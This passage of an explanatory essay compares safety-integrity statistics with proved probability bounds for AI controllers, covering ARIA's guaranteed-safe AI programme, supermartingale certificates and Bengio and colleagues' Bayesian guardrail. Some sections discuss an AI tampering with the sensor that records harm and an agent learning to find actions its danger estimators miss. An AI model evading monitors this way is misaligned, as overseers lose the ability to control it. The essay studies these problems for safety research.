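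Hauge and Lundteigen suggest updating the rates about every third year. Vatn's version follows the same cycle but gives old data slightly less weight each time, since equipment ages and plants remove known causes of failure. He also includes a supplier's estimate that comes without data by treating it as if it rested on two to four observed failures. SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023) is the latest revision of the 2008 document. Extracting and interpreting data from various systems still takes considerable manual effort, according to SINTEF's *new knowledge and specifications for a safe and more efficient process sector*.

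### What a year of counting can miss

Three failures in a year are strong evidence against the assumed rate, but there will often be fewer than three even when the assumed rate is too low. If the true rate is 3e-6 per hour, high enough to take the trip out of the SIL 2 band, the chance of three or more failures in the first year is only 15%. Over ten years, the company could set the alarm at ten failures with a similar risk of a false alarm, and it would then detect the error about 84% of the time.

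A year without failures is even weaker evidence, since it is the most likely result at 1e-6 per hour and still has about a 27% chance at 3e-6. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1e-6, the company would need about 3 million hours without a failure, which would take nearly seven years with all fifty trips.

The demand rate is much easier to check. Hauge and Lundteigen include it among the design assumptions that a plant may have to follow up. The calculation for the vessel assumed one demand a year, so fifty vessels should produce about fifty demands a year. Under that assumption, the probability of 75 demands in a year is less than one in a thousand. If the vessels produced that many, the engineers would know that the learned controller was letting the pressure reach the trip point too often. They would then have to use the PFH column, where the trip reaches only SIL 1.

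Common-cause failure rates are harder to check. If each vessel had two trips and a β of 10%, a common cause would disable both at a rate of 1e-7 per hour, so fifty pairs would have one such failure about every 23 years. The plant could therefore check each trip's failure rate reasonably well but learn almost nothing about β, even though common-cause failures account for 95% of the pair's PFDavg. Only pooled data help with this. The β values in the 2021 PDS handbook, for example, come from a study of about 12,000 maintenance notes.

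Operating experience may not be enough to establish even the basic failure rate of a logic unit. Hauge and Lundteigen note that a plant may see few or no failures of such a device in its lifetime. If the design rate is 1e-8 per hour and its uncertainty is the same size, it takes about 10,000 years of operation for experience to carry as much weight as the design rate in the formula. To prevent such a low estimate from outweighing the data, they set a minimum of 5e-7 per hour for the conservative value in the calculation.

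### Failure-free testing

A more direct approach is to ignore the components and observe whether the whole safety function works. This suits software, which has no parts that wear out, and it requires no assumption about β.

Suppose a function fails each demand with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it handles n demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below a limit L, we need to see it handle enough demands without a failure that a function with p = L would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. For small L, this number is about 3/L. The same reasoning applies to a constant failure rate per hour, with hours in place of demands.

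| SIL | Failure-free demands needed | Failure-free hours needed | The same in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,000 |

These numbers are for the upper limit of each band, which is the least that a function has to achieve. With one demand a year on each vessel, the fifty vessels could confirm SIL 2 in six years and SIL 4 in 600. One failure raises the number of demands needed for SIL 4 from 30,000 to about 47,000, if nobody changes the function afterwards. People usually do change software after a failure, and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that the changed program is a new item, so its record starts again from zero.

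In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini argued that observing software in operation can support only modest claims about its reliability. If all we know about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that using several independently written programs doesn't avoid this limit, because it would take just as much testing to show that the programs fail independently.

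Simulation can partly make up for limited operating experience with functions that act on demand. A test rig that presents the trip's software with one simulated pressure rise a minute can run 30,000 in three weeks. The results are good evidence about real demands only if the simulated demands resemble them, including the rare and awkward ones, and tests on the rig cannot show whether they do. Simulation helps less with functions that work continuously, since a thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years to reach 300 million hours.

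Engineers can use experience to confirm or refute the failure rates of common components and the less strict targets for whole functions. In practice, nobody has observed a failure rate as low as SIL 4 requires for a complete system. For the strictest targets, engineers therefore have to calculate the rate from component rates and assumptions about independence, and rely on the standard's rules for design and development.

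### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are one of the few AI applications with enough public use for this kind of calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a study by researchers at the driverless-taxi company Waymo, covers the company's driving with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

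Crashes with injuries are common enough for 56.7 million miles to reveal a difference of that size, but deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Human drivers at that rate would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would have been weak evidence.

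The record therefore supports a claim about this fleet's average injury rate in the cities where it drove, with the mix of software versions it used. It is much weaker evidence for a city with snow, or for a new version that handles intersections differently. Even so, the injury rate came from counting crashes on real roads and required no mathematical model of other drivers.

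## How a guaranteed-safe AI bound is proved

A verifier derives the probability bound for the vessel's controller from the world model. It can do this before the controller has run any batches, whereas a fleet of cars has to drive for years before anyone can measure its safety.

### A limit on harm, calculated inside the model

ARIA's 2024 programme thesis gives an example of what a verifier might have to prove about an AI controller. In words, the specification is

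P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would not have come to harm if it had done nothing) < 0.0001

Each part of this is a calculation in the world model. The model takes a controller and a set of outcomes for everything left to chance, such as the quality of the chemicals or whether a pump fails, and returns a history of what happens next. For each set of outcomes there are two histories, one with the AI controller and one with a stand-in that does nothing. A set counts against the AI controller if somebody is hurt in the AI controller's history but not in the stand-in's. The probability in the formula is the total probability of all such sets. "Harmed" is itself a condition on the state of the model, so the calculation involves no real injuries.

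Because the specification compares the controller with doing nothing, harm that would have happened anyway doesn't count against the controller, but the comparison also has some odd consequences. If we applied the specification to the vessel's trip, a trip that never opens would satisfy it perfectly, because it behaves exactly like the do-nothing stand-in, even though it is worthless as a safety function. Now suppose doing nothing would injure someone in one batch in 1,000, and the controller prevents all of these injuries but causes different ones in one batch in 2,000. The controller halves the number of injuries but fails the specification, because its probability of causing an injury in a batch, 0.0005, is five times the limit.

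Dalrymple and colleagues sketch another definition of harm that avoids the problem with the trip. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. If the default is that nobody gets hurt, a trip that stays shut does cause harm, because opening would have prevented the injury. They present this definition only as a starting point and expect it to be hard to build into a complex world model.

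ARIA's formula also has no unit of time, so the limit of 0.0001 applies to whatever period the model covers. If the vessel runs 1,000 batches a year, a limit of 0.0001 per batch allows one harmful batch every ten years, while a limit of 0.0001 per year allows one every 10,000 years.

### Every starting condition on the list

Developers' usual tests of AI models give an average over the questions they happened to choose. ARIA would prefer a limit that holds separately for every starting condition in an infinite family. For the vessel, the family might combine every feed temperature from 15 to 35 degrees with every starting pressure at or below the set point. If even one combination exceeds the limit, the claim is false, however rarely that combination occurs.

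In this respect the AI bound is stricter than PFDavg, which averages the safer weeks just after a proof test with the riskier weeks just before the next one.

However, somebody has to write down the family of starting conditions. In ARIA's plan, it is part of the safety specification, and people review every change to it. A batch that starts at 40 degrees is outside that family, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, even if the controller would have handled it well.

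### What counts as a guarantee

Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria for a guaranteed-safe AI system, in what they number Definition 3.1:

- The safety specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
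- The world model covers every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimates the range of things that could happen.

A verifier can establish only the guarantee in the middle of this list. People have to judge whether the model leaves anything out and decide how much risk is acceptable, as they do when they set a tolerable hazard rate for a plant.

An appendix to the paper restates the definition in symbols. The AI system is a policy π, which takes everything observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a violation. The verifier V calculates or estimates that number and may return a range instead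 of a single value. The system qualifies if V(π, m) lies in a permitted set. For the vessel, the verifier might return the range 0 to 0.00002, and the permitted set might be everything below 0.0001.

In the formal definition, π and m are both mathematical objects. The definition does not include the real vessel or require m to resemble the equipment. That requirement appears only in the verbal definition, which states that the model "should" cover all relevant effects.

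The model gives a set of distributions so that it can represent ignorance as well as chance. If engineers know that a valve sticks on one attempt in 100, they can put that probability in the model. If they know that an operator might do any of three things but not how likely each one is, they can list all three, and the verifier must then show that the limit holds whichever one the operator does. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both accurate and understandable.

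They also rank verifiers by the strength of the evidence they produce.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–2 | Runs improvised tests, or a standard set of them |
| 3–5 | Generates tests automatically, at the higher levels by searching for inputs that cause failures |
| 6 | Estimates probabilities by a method that would cover every case if it ran forever |
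| 7 | Does the same, but searches the most worrying cases first |
| 8 | Does the same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider level 8, 9 or 10 necessary for strong guarantees. Their definition also covers an "asymptotic guarantee", which levels 6 and 7 provide. An estimate with this guarantee approaches the right answer as computing time increases, but its remaining error at any given moment is unknown. It would be hard to compare such an estimate with a failure-rate target, because an engineer who has to show a figure below 0.01 needs to know that it is below 0.01 now.

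ARIA nevertheless widened its plans in this direction in August 2024. It had originally asked for proved upper limits, and the revised thesis covers levels 7 to 9. ARIA also began to explore a looser kind of certificate, a record of a randomised calculation. An inspector would check that each step is valid and that the random numbers came from a public source. These checks would prevent developers from repeating the calculation until they got a convenient answer, but would not show that it had run for long enough.

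### A certificate for the vessel

Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. For example, it takes some work to discover that 8,051 is not prime, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The factors are a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. ARIA wants to use certificates so that powerful AI systems can search for safety proofs without anyone having to trust them. An AI system might find a certificate by a process nobody understands, and a simple program would then check it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a few hundred lines of human-written code to be enough for such a checker.

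The certificate for the vessel is a function. Suppose that in the world model, under the learned controller, each move takes the pressure up one step with probability 0.1 or down one step with probability 0.9. A batch starts at the set point, five steps below the trip point. We want an upper limit on the probability that the pressure ever reaches the trip point.

Define h as

h = (1/9)^(steps left to the trip point)

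At the set point, h is (1/9)^5, or 1/59,049. Each step up multiplies h by nine and each step down divides it by nine, and at the trip point h equals 1. The expected value of h after the next move is therefore

0.1 × 9h + 0.9 × h/9 = 0.9h + 0.1h = h

On average, h doesn't change, so it is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. ARIA lists supermartingales as one type of certificate.

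The limit follows almost immediately. Since h never rises in expectation, its expected value at the end of the batch is at most its starting value of 1/59,049. (If the pressure reaches the trip point, we stop the batch there, with h equal to 1.) But h is never negative, so its expected value is also at least the probability of reaching the trip point multiplied by 1. Therefore

P(pressure ever reaches the trip point) ≤ (1/9)^5 ≈ 0.000017

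The same reasoning applies to gambling. Someone who takes £1 into a casino where every game is fair has at most a 1 in 59,049 chance of ever leaving with £59,049, because otherwise they could expect to make a profit. The general result is called Ville's inequality, after Jean Ville, who published it in 1939.

This proof is short enough to reach level 10. The limit applies to a batch of any length and is the exact probability for an endless batch. With 1,000 batches a year, the pressure should reach the trip point at most 0.017 times a year on average, or about once every 59 years.

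We could also estimate the limit by simulating batches in the world model. If none of 30,000 simulated batches reached the trip point, we would have 95% confidence that the probability of reaching it is below 0.0001 per batch. The certificate gives a limit about six times lower, with no sampling error.

The certificate works for any probability p of an upward move up to 0.1, so the developers need only an upper limit on p. The expected next value of h is 9p + (1 − p)/9 times the current one, which is no more than 1 whenever p is 0.1 or less. The developers could therefore write a model in which p changes from one move to the next in any pattern within that limit, and the same function would prove the same bound. The proof fails if p is above 0.1.

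### What the checker confirms

The checker for this certificate has to confirm four facts about h:

- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 at the trip point.
- In every state of the model, its expected next value is no higher than its current value.
- At every starting condition on the list, it is no higher than the claimed limit.

These checks can catch mistakes. For example, the list of starting conditions might include batches that begin one step above the set point. At that pressure h is (1/9)^4, or about 0.00015, so the checker would reject a claim that the probability is below 0.0001 for every starting condition.

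In the model above, the pressure can fall without limit, so a long run of downward moves takes it far from danger. If the controller instead never let the pressure fall below the set point, a downward move from there would leave it unchanged. The expected next value of h at the set point would then be 0.9h + 0.1 × 9h, or 1.8h. This is higher than the current value, so the checker would reject the certificate. The rejection would be correct, because pressure held at the set point would have a new chance to climb at every move.

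The developers could repair the proof by allowing for this increase. Each move from the set point adds at most 0.8/59,049 to the expected value of h, so a batch of 100 moves has a limit of 81/59,049, or about 0.0014, which is 81 times the original limit. The new limit would be too high to show that the trip faces at most one demand a year, because 1,000 batches could produce up to 1.4 demands.

The checker tests whether a certificate fits the model, but it cannot test which of these two models fits the vessel. The check also assumes that upward moves have a probability of at most 0.1, that the pressure never jumps two steps at once, and that the trip point is at a safe pressure. ARIA calls the world model the "root of trust" for the whole arrangement and expects teams of people to audit it, so the model has to be in a language that people can read.

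The plant must also run the same controller that the proof covers. A stretch goal in ARIA's 2024 plan was a tool that would turn a verified neural network into working software, with high assurance that the software computes the same function as the network.

Proofs about real controllers are much harder than this one. The 0.1 in the example summarises, among other things, what the neural network does at every pressure and how the vessel responds. A real state would include temperatures, flow rates and valve positions, all of which vary continuously, so a checker couldn't go through the states one at a time. ARIA proposed dividing the states into a finite number of regions and certifying each region separately.

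Nobody is likely to guess the right function for such a system either. ARIA's 2026 thesis proposes training a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Errors in training would not make the proof unsound, because the checker still has to confirm that the trained function meets the conditions everywhere. If the function fails in some states, those states can be used as examples in the next round of training.

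### Bounds over many candidate models

The proof so far uses a single world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that starts with many candidate models, called theories, and learns from data which are plausible. For the vessel, the theories might be 1,024 models with different probabilities of an upward move.

Each theory has a prior weight, which is its probability before any data arrive. After each observation, the system updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight from theories that predicted the observation badly to those that predicted it well. The updated weights are called the posterior. Before each action, the system calculates the probability of harm under the plausible theories and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

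It is difficult to decide which theories the system should use. If it averages them all, a correct theory with little weight may have too little effect on the result. Always using the most pessimistic theory would probably stop the system from ever acting, since a long list is likely to include one that predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic theory from a set of credible ones. They rank the theories from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

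Their main result, Proposition 4.5, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm given by any credible theory

This holds at every moment and for every action the system might consider, provided the true theory is on the list with a prior weight above zero and α is less than δ times that weight.

The proof again uses Ville's inequality, here applied to 1 divided by the posterior weight of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that this number never rises in expectation if the data come from the true theory. The chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory stays above δ times its prior weight. In that case, if α is lower than δ times the prior weight, the true theory stays in the credible set, and the most pessimistic member of the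 set must predict at least as much harm as the true theory does.

Each of 1,024 equally weighted theories has a prior weight of about 0.001. If δ is 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.000049. A theory then stays in the credible set until it is roughly 20,000 times less probable than the theories ranked above it combined, so excluding a pessimistic theory takes a lot of evidence.

The 5% chance that misleading data make the limit wrong at some point is also high by the standards of functional safety. Reducing it to 0.01% requires an α below about 0.0000001, which would keep theories in the set until they were about ten million times less probable than their rivals. A longer list of theories has a similar effect because it leaves less prior weight for each one.

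Bengio and colleagues prove two other limits. The simpler one doesn't need a credible set, but it multiplies the estimated harm by 1/(δ × prior weight), which is 20,480 in this example. A theory with a weight of 1% that predicts a 1% chance of harm would then give a limit of about 2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The other, Proposition 3.3, applies only when observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. An agent that learns from its own actions doesn't meet this condition, because what it observes depends on what it chose to do. Proposition 3.3 has no δ, but it holds only after some unspecified number of observations.

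The credible-set approach relies on a weaker assumption than the vessel's certificate does. The developers don't have to know which model is right, but they do have to include it on the list. If it isn't on the list, even a huge amount of data may not help. Bengio and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing a fair coin when the only theories considered are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

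The paper also considers a system that interferes with the record of harm. Suppose one theory defines harm as the pressure reaching the trip point, and another defines it as the pressure sensor reporting this. While the sensor works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other. If the sensor fails, the data will favour the wrong theory, because they come from the sensor. But with a small enough α, both theories will probably stay in the credible set until the sensor fails. If the correct theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the system can refuse the first action that would disable it.

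### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these limits in a simple simulated game. An agent chooses among ten options, called arms, up to 25 times per episode. The agent can see which of ten features each arm has, but a hidden list determines which features carry a reward. The agent receives one point for each rewarded feature of the arm it chose, plus or minus random noise. It starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely.

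If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Bengio and colleagues chose this design to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety.

The experiment compared several guardrails over 10,000 episodes. Each one blocks any arm whose estimated probability of causing an explosion exceeds a cut-off, and the episode ends if it blocks all ten. One guardrail uses the credible set, another uses the limit for independent data, and a third averages over all the theories. A fourth is given the true theory, to show what a guardrail could achieve with perfect knowledge.

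| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory (cheating) | Almost none with a low cut-off, many with a cut-off of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over all theories | None with a low cut-off, many with a higher one | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Few, even with a higher cut-off | Low, because it blocks almost every arm |
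| Credible set, α near 1 | Many, because it rarely blocks an arm | Higher up to a point, then lower as early explosions cut episodes short |
| Limit for independent data | Few | Low |

Even an agent with perfect knowledge can cause an explosion if the cut-off is too high. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times in a row has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

With α in the middle of its range, the credible-set guardrail performed about as well as the average over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But these useful settings probably had no guarantee, because with 1,024 equally weighted theories, Proposition 4.5 guarantees nothing once α is above about 0.001. At settings with a strong guarantee, the guardrail allowed the agent to do very little.

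The limit also held more often than the theory requires, but this good overall record came from less dangerous actions. Bengio and colleagues found that for actions with a true 50% chance of an explosion, where failures matter most, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger if α was large.

The game was also an ideal setting for the method, because the true theory was always on the list and, with only 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate every weight exactly. A realistic world model would have far too many rival theories for exact calculation, so Bengio and colleagues propose to train neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for the most pessimistic credible theory. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, since an agent might learn to find actions whose danger the networks miss. They also leave open how to limit excessive caution and how to turn a safety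 rule written in ordinary language into a probability.

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio is optimistic about the estimation problem because the estimates can improve with computing power and do not need unlimited data. More powerful computers may therefore make AI systems safer in the long run, but such estimates are level 6 or 7 results on the scale above. A guardrail built on them will lack the proved limit in Proposition 4.5 until somebody can say how large the remaining error is.

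### Where the programme stands

In 2024, ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check whether another AI system's behaviour stays within an agreed specification. The plan covered tools, applications and machine learning, and ARIA intended to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning strand. The non-profit would have trained advanced AI models to write world models, search for certificates and produce controllers that a verifier could certify. The aim was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller with proved limits that also performed better than uncertified ones.

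ARIA funded an initial phase in which up to five teams spent three and a half months on full proposals, but it stopped the selection before choosing a winner. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained the decision in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025. He had come to expect that general-purpose AI models would soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated effort, and he thought he would probably have selected no team. Dalrymple is now the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann is its director.

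The May 2026 thesis moved the £18 million to the tools. ARIA expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027. The thesis's mathematics is largely unchanged from 2024, including the comparison with doing nothing and the use of supermartingales as certificates.

ARIA's larger political aim has changed more. It had hoped that a successful demonstration would help persuade countries to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. It now considers a timely international consensus on this less likely and has turned to making society more resilient instead.

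The move to cybersecurity also changes what the first proofs will be about. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall, and ARIA's current funding call is for security software with machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A model for such software has to describe other programs and what an attacker can do, which is probably easier than describing a chemical reaction or the people who work near it. A separate team will attack each verified system. If an attack succeeds despite a valid proof, the developers will know that one of their assumptions was false.

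## What the bound is worth if the world model is wrong

The certificate for the vessel's controller holds as long as each move is upward with a probability of 0.1 or less. Suppose the developers took that value from trials with an older catalyst, and with the current one the true probability is 0.2. The chance that an endless batch reaches the trip point is then

(0.2 / 0.8)^5 = (1/4)^5 = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.00098

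This is 58 times the certified limit of 0.000017, but the proof is still valid because it is about the model, which hasn't changed.

With 1,000 batches a year, the expected number of demands on the trip rises from 0.017 to 0.98 a year. The trip fails on about 0.44% of demands, so the vessel should fail to vent about once every 234 years instead of once every 13,500.

| True chance of an upward move | Chance of reaching the trip point, per batch | Multiple of the certified limit | Demands per year |
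|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.000017 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 0.11 | 0.000029 | 1.7 | 0.029 |
| 0.15 | 0.00017 | 10 | 0.17 |
| 0.20 | 0.00098 | 58 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 0.014 | 850 | 14 |
| 0.40 | 0.13 | 7,800 | 132 |

The result is this sensitive because the trip point is five steps away, so the calculation raises the error to the fifth power. If the trip point were ten steps away, the certified limit would fall to 3 in 10 billion, but the same error would make it too low by a factor of 3,300.

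The trip limits how often the vessel can fail to vent, and this limit doesn't depend on the controller's world model. However often the controller lets the pressure rise, venting can fail no more often than the trip breaks, which is about once in 114 years if the plant repairs it each time.

The model can also be wrong in ways that no choice of parameter would fix. Suppose once in 10,000 batches an impurity sets off a runaway reaction, which takes the pressure straight from the set point to the trip point. The model cannot represent this jump, because it only allows moves of one step. Even if 0.1 is right for ordinary moves, the chance of a demand is now at least 0.0001 per batch, about six times the certified limit.

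### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophes such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They argue that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. To get the probability of the disaster itself, we have to include the other case:

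P(harm) = P(harm if the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(harm if the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

The last factor is the model doubt, the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters to the bound.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of that comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

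For a proved bound, the formula gives an upper limit on the total. The table compares bounds of one in 10,000 and one in a billion.

| Model doubt | Chance of harm if the model is wrong | Total with a bound of 0.0001 | Total with a bound of 1e-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | up to 1 (no limit known) | 0.0101 | 0.0100 |
| 1% | up to 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| 1% | up to 0.001 | 0.00011 | 0.00001 |
| 0.01% | up to 1 (no limit known) | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

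If the developers have 1% doubt about the world model and no bound on the probability of harm if it is wrong, they can claim only that the probability of harm is below about 1%. Proving a bound 100,000 times stronger under the model barely changes this. They would do better to reduce the doubt or to bound the probability of harm if the model is wrong. For example, if the vessel's developers are 99% sure that the probability of an upward move is at most 0.1, and certain that it is at most 0.2, the probability of harm is at most 0.000027 per batch.

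To judge how much doubt is reasonable, Ord and colleagues looked at how often scientific papers are retracted. According to one analysis of a biomedical database, journals would retract an estimated one in 1,000 to one in 100 papers if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Even though lives depend on the arithmetic, hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

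These rates mix several kinds of error. Ord and colleagues separate errors in the calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. A machine-checked certificate almost eliminates calculation errors, which is an advantage over the risk assessments they discuss, but it does nothing about the other two kinds. Ord and colleagues' example of a model error is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of a theory error, since nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

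A flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger is greater than estimated. The safety report for the RHIC, an American particle accelerator, relied on a calculation that put the risk of one kind of disaster below 2 in a billion per year. After the accelerator had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a serious flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence that the risk was low, but any living observer would find that the Earth had survived, whatever the risk. When they corrected the error, the limit fell to one in a trillion.

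Doubt could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. Their argument is a little weaker for a proved upper bound, since the true probability may already be far below it. But the formula still gives the strongest claim anyone can make.

Ord and colleagues accept that doubt about a calculation never reaches zero, but a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions can reduce it. This is their response to another objection, that remaining doubt prevents any calculation from showing that anything is safe. They praise Giddings and Mangano's safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for offering such arguments. Giddings and Mangano argue that any black holes would evaporate, that if they did not they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that if both claims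 failed, the survival of dense stars would still rule out rapid damage to the Earth.

Such an analysis can justify confidence without justifying every number people attach to it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke at a conference of probabilities below 1e-40. An unnoticed error in the physics is certainly much more likely than that.

### An error rate for each step

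Dalrymple and colleagues include a correction for model error in a footnote. Suppose that a specification covers n steps, and that at each step the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε. A controller that provably satisfies the specification in the model should then satisfy it in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and n is 10,000, this is about 0.99. The remaining 1% is 100 times the limit of 0.0001 in ARIA's example specification, and meeting that limit would require an ε of one in 100 million. A batch in the vessel is shorter, perhaps 100 moves. With ε at one in a million, the correction adds about 0.0001 to the certified 0.000017, so most of the total comes from model error.

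The formula suits errors that can newly arise at each step, such as a rare disturbance that the model leaves out. It is a poor fit for a wrong parameter, which is wrong from the first step onward. If the developers think there is a 1% chance that the value 0.1 is wrong, that chance already applies at the first step, so ε cannot be one in a million. But if ε is set to 1%, the formula gives a guarantee of practically zero over 10,000 steps, even though there is a 99% chance that the model is right throughout. The chance of this kind of error should be counted once for the whole model.

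In functional safety terms, the footnote treats model error as random, but many of the errors that worry critics are systematic.

It is also unclear where the value of ε would come from. Dalrymple and colleagues only suppose that "we have reason to believe" it. Observation could supply a value for errors that are visible when they occur, such as a jump of five steps. But supporting a value of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about 3 million steps without an error. One vessel would need 30 years for this, and the result would apply only to the conditions it met in that time. A wrong parameter is harder to detect because a single upward move is possible whether its probability is 0.1 or 0.2. Without data, the value of ε is an expert's opinion about the model.

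### Calculated risks and actual accidents

The Space Shuttle and nuclear power both operated long enough to have accidents, so their records give us some idea of how far to trust small calculated probabilities.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the January 1986 breakup of the Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest. He pointed out that at management's figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

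The Space Shuttle flew 135 missions and two orbiters were lost, a rate of about one in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million under management's estimate of one loss in 100,000 flights, and 39% under the engineers' estimate of one in 100.

People still disagree about what anyone could have known. A NASA assessment near the end of the programme, reported by collectSPACE, found that the Shuttle had become ten times safer since its first flight in 1981. If so, even 1 in 100 was probably too optimistic for the early flights. The programme's manager, John Shannon, said there had been "no way to know at the time". That may be true of the exact risk, but the engineers' estimate was much closer than management's.

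Management's figure was also very different from a proved bound. NASA at first relied mainly on qualitative hazard analyses, and Safie and Fuller, two NASA engineers, date its extensive use of quantitative methods to the period after the accident. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that rough expert estimates are often all that is available. The Shuttle case is therefore a warning about small numbers stated with confidence in general, and only indirectly about numbers that come from a model.

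Nuclear power is a closer comparison because engineers calculate the chance of an accident from explicit models of pumps, valves and operators. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for a combined total of about 14,500 years, and the three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, had melted cores in five reactors.

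| What is counted | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 0.73 | 3 | 4% |
| Reactors with melted cores worldwide | 0.73 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Accidents in the US (about 4,000 reactor-years) | 0.2 | 1 | 18% |

It is debatable which row is the fairest test. The study analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with quite different physics. The three core meltdowns at Fukushima were not independent, because one tsunami disabled the whole site. But some counts include partial melting in smaller and experimental reactors, which makes the record look worse. The 1975 figure could easily have been right for American plants, but it was probably too low by a factor of about four to seven when applied to the whole world.

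An official review in 1978 concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty, without trying to decide whether its figure was too high or too low. Fukushima later showed how an assumption about something other than the machinery can dominate the result. The tsunami was more than twice as high as the plant's designers had allowed for, so it overwhelmed several backup systems at once, however reliable each one was.

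An error of this size would be tolerable for many purposes. But the calculated figures for newer reactor designs are often below one in a million per year, and testing figures that low directly would require the world's reactors to run for thousands of years.

### The critics and the replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that guaranteed-safe AI will not produce strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. He writes that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that at best we may get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

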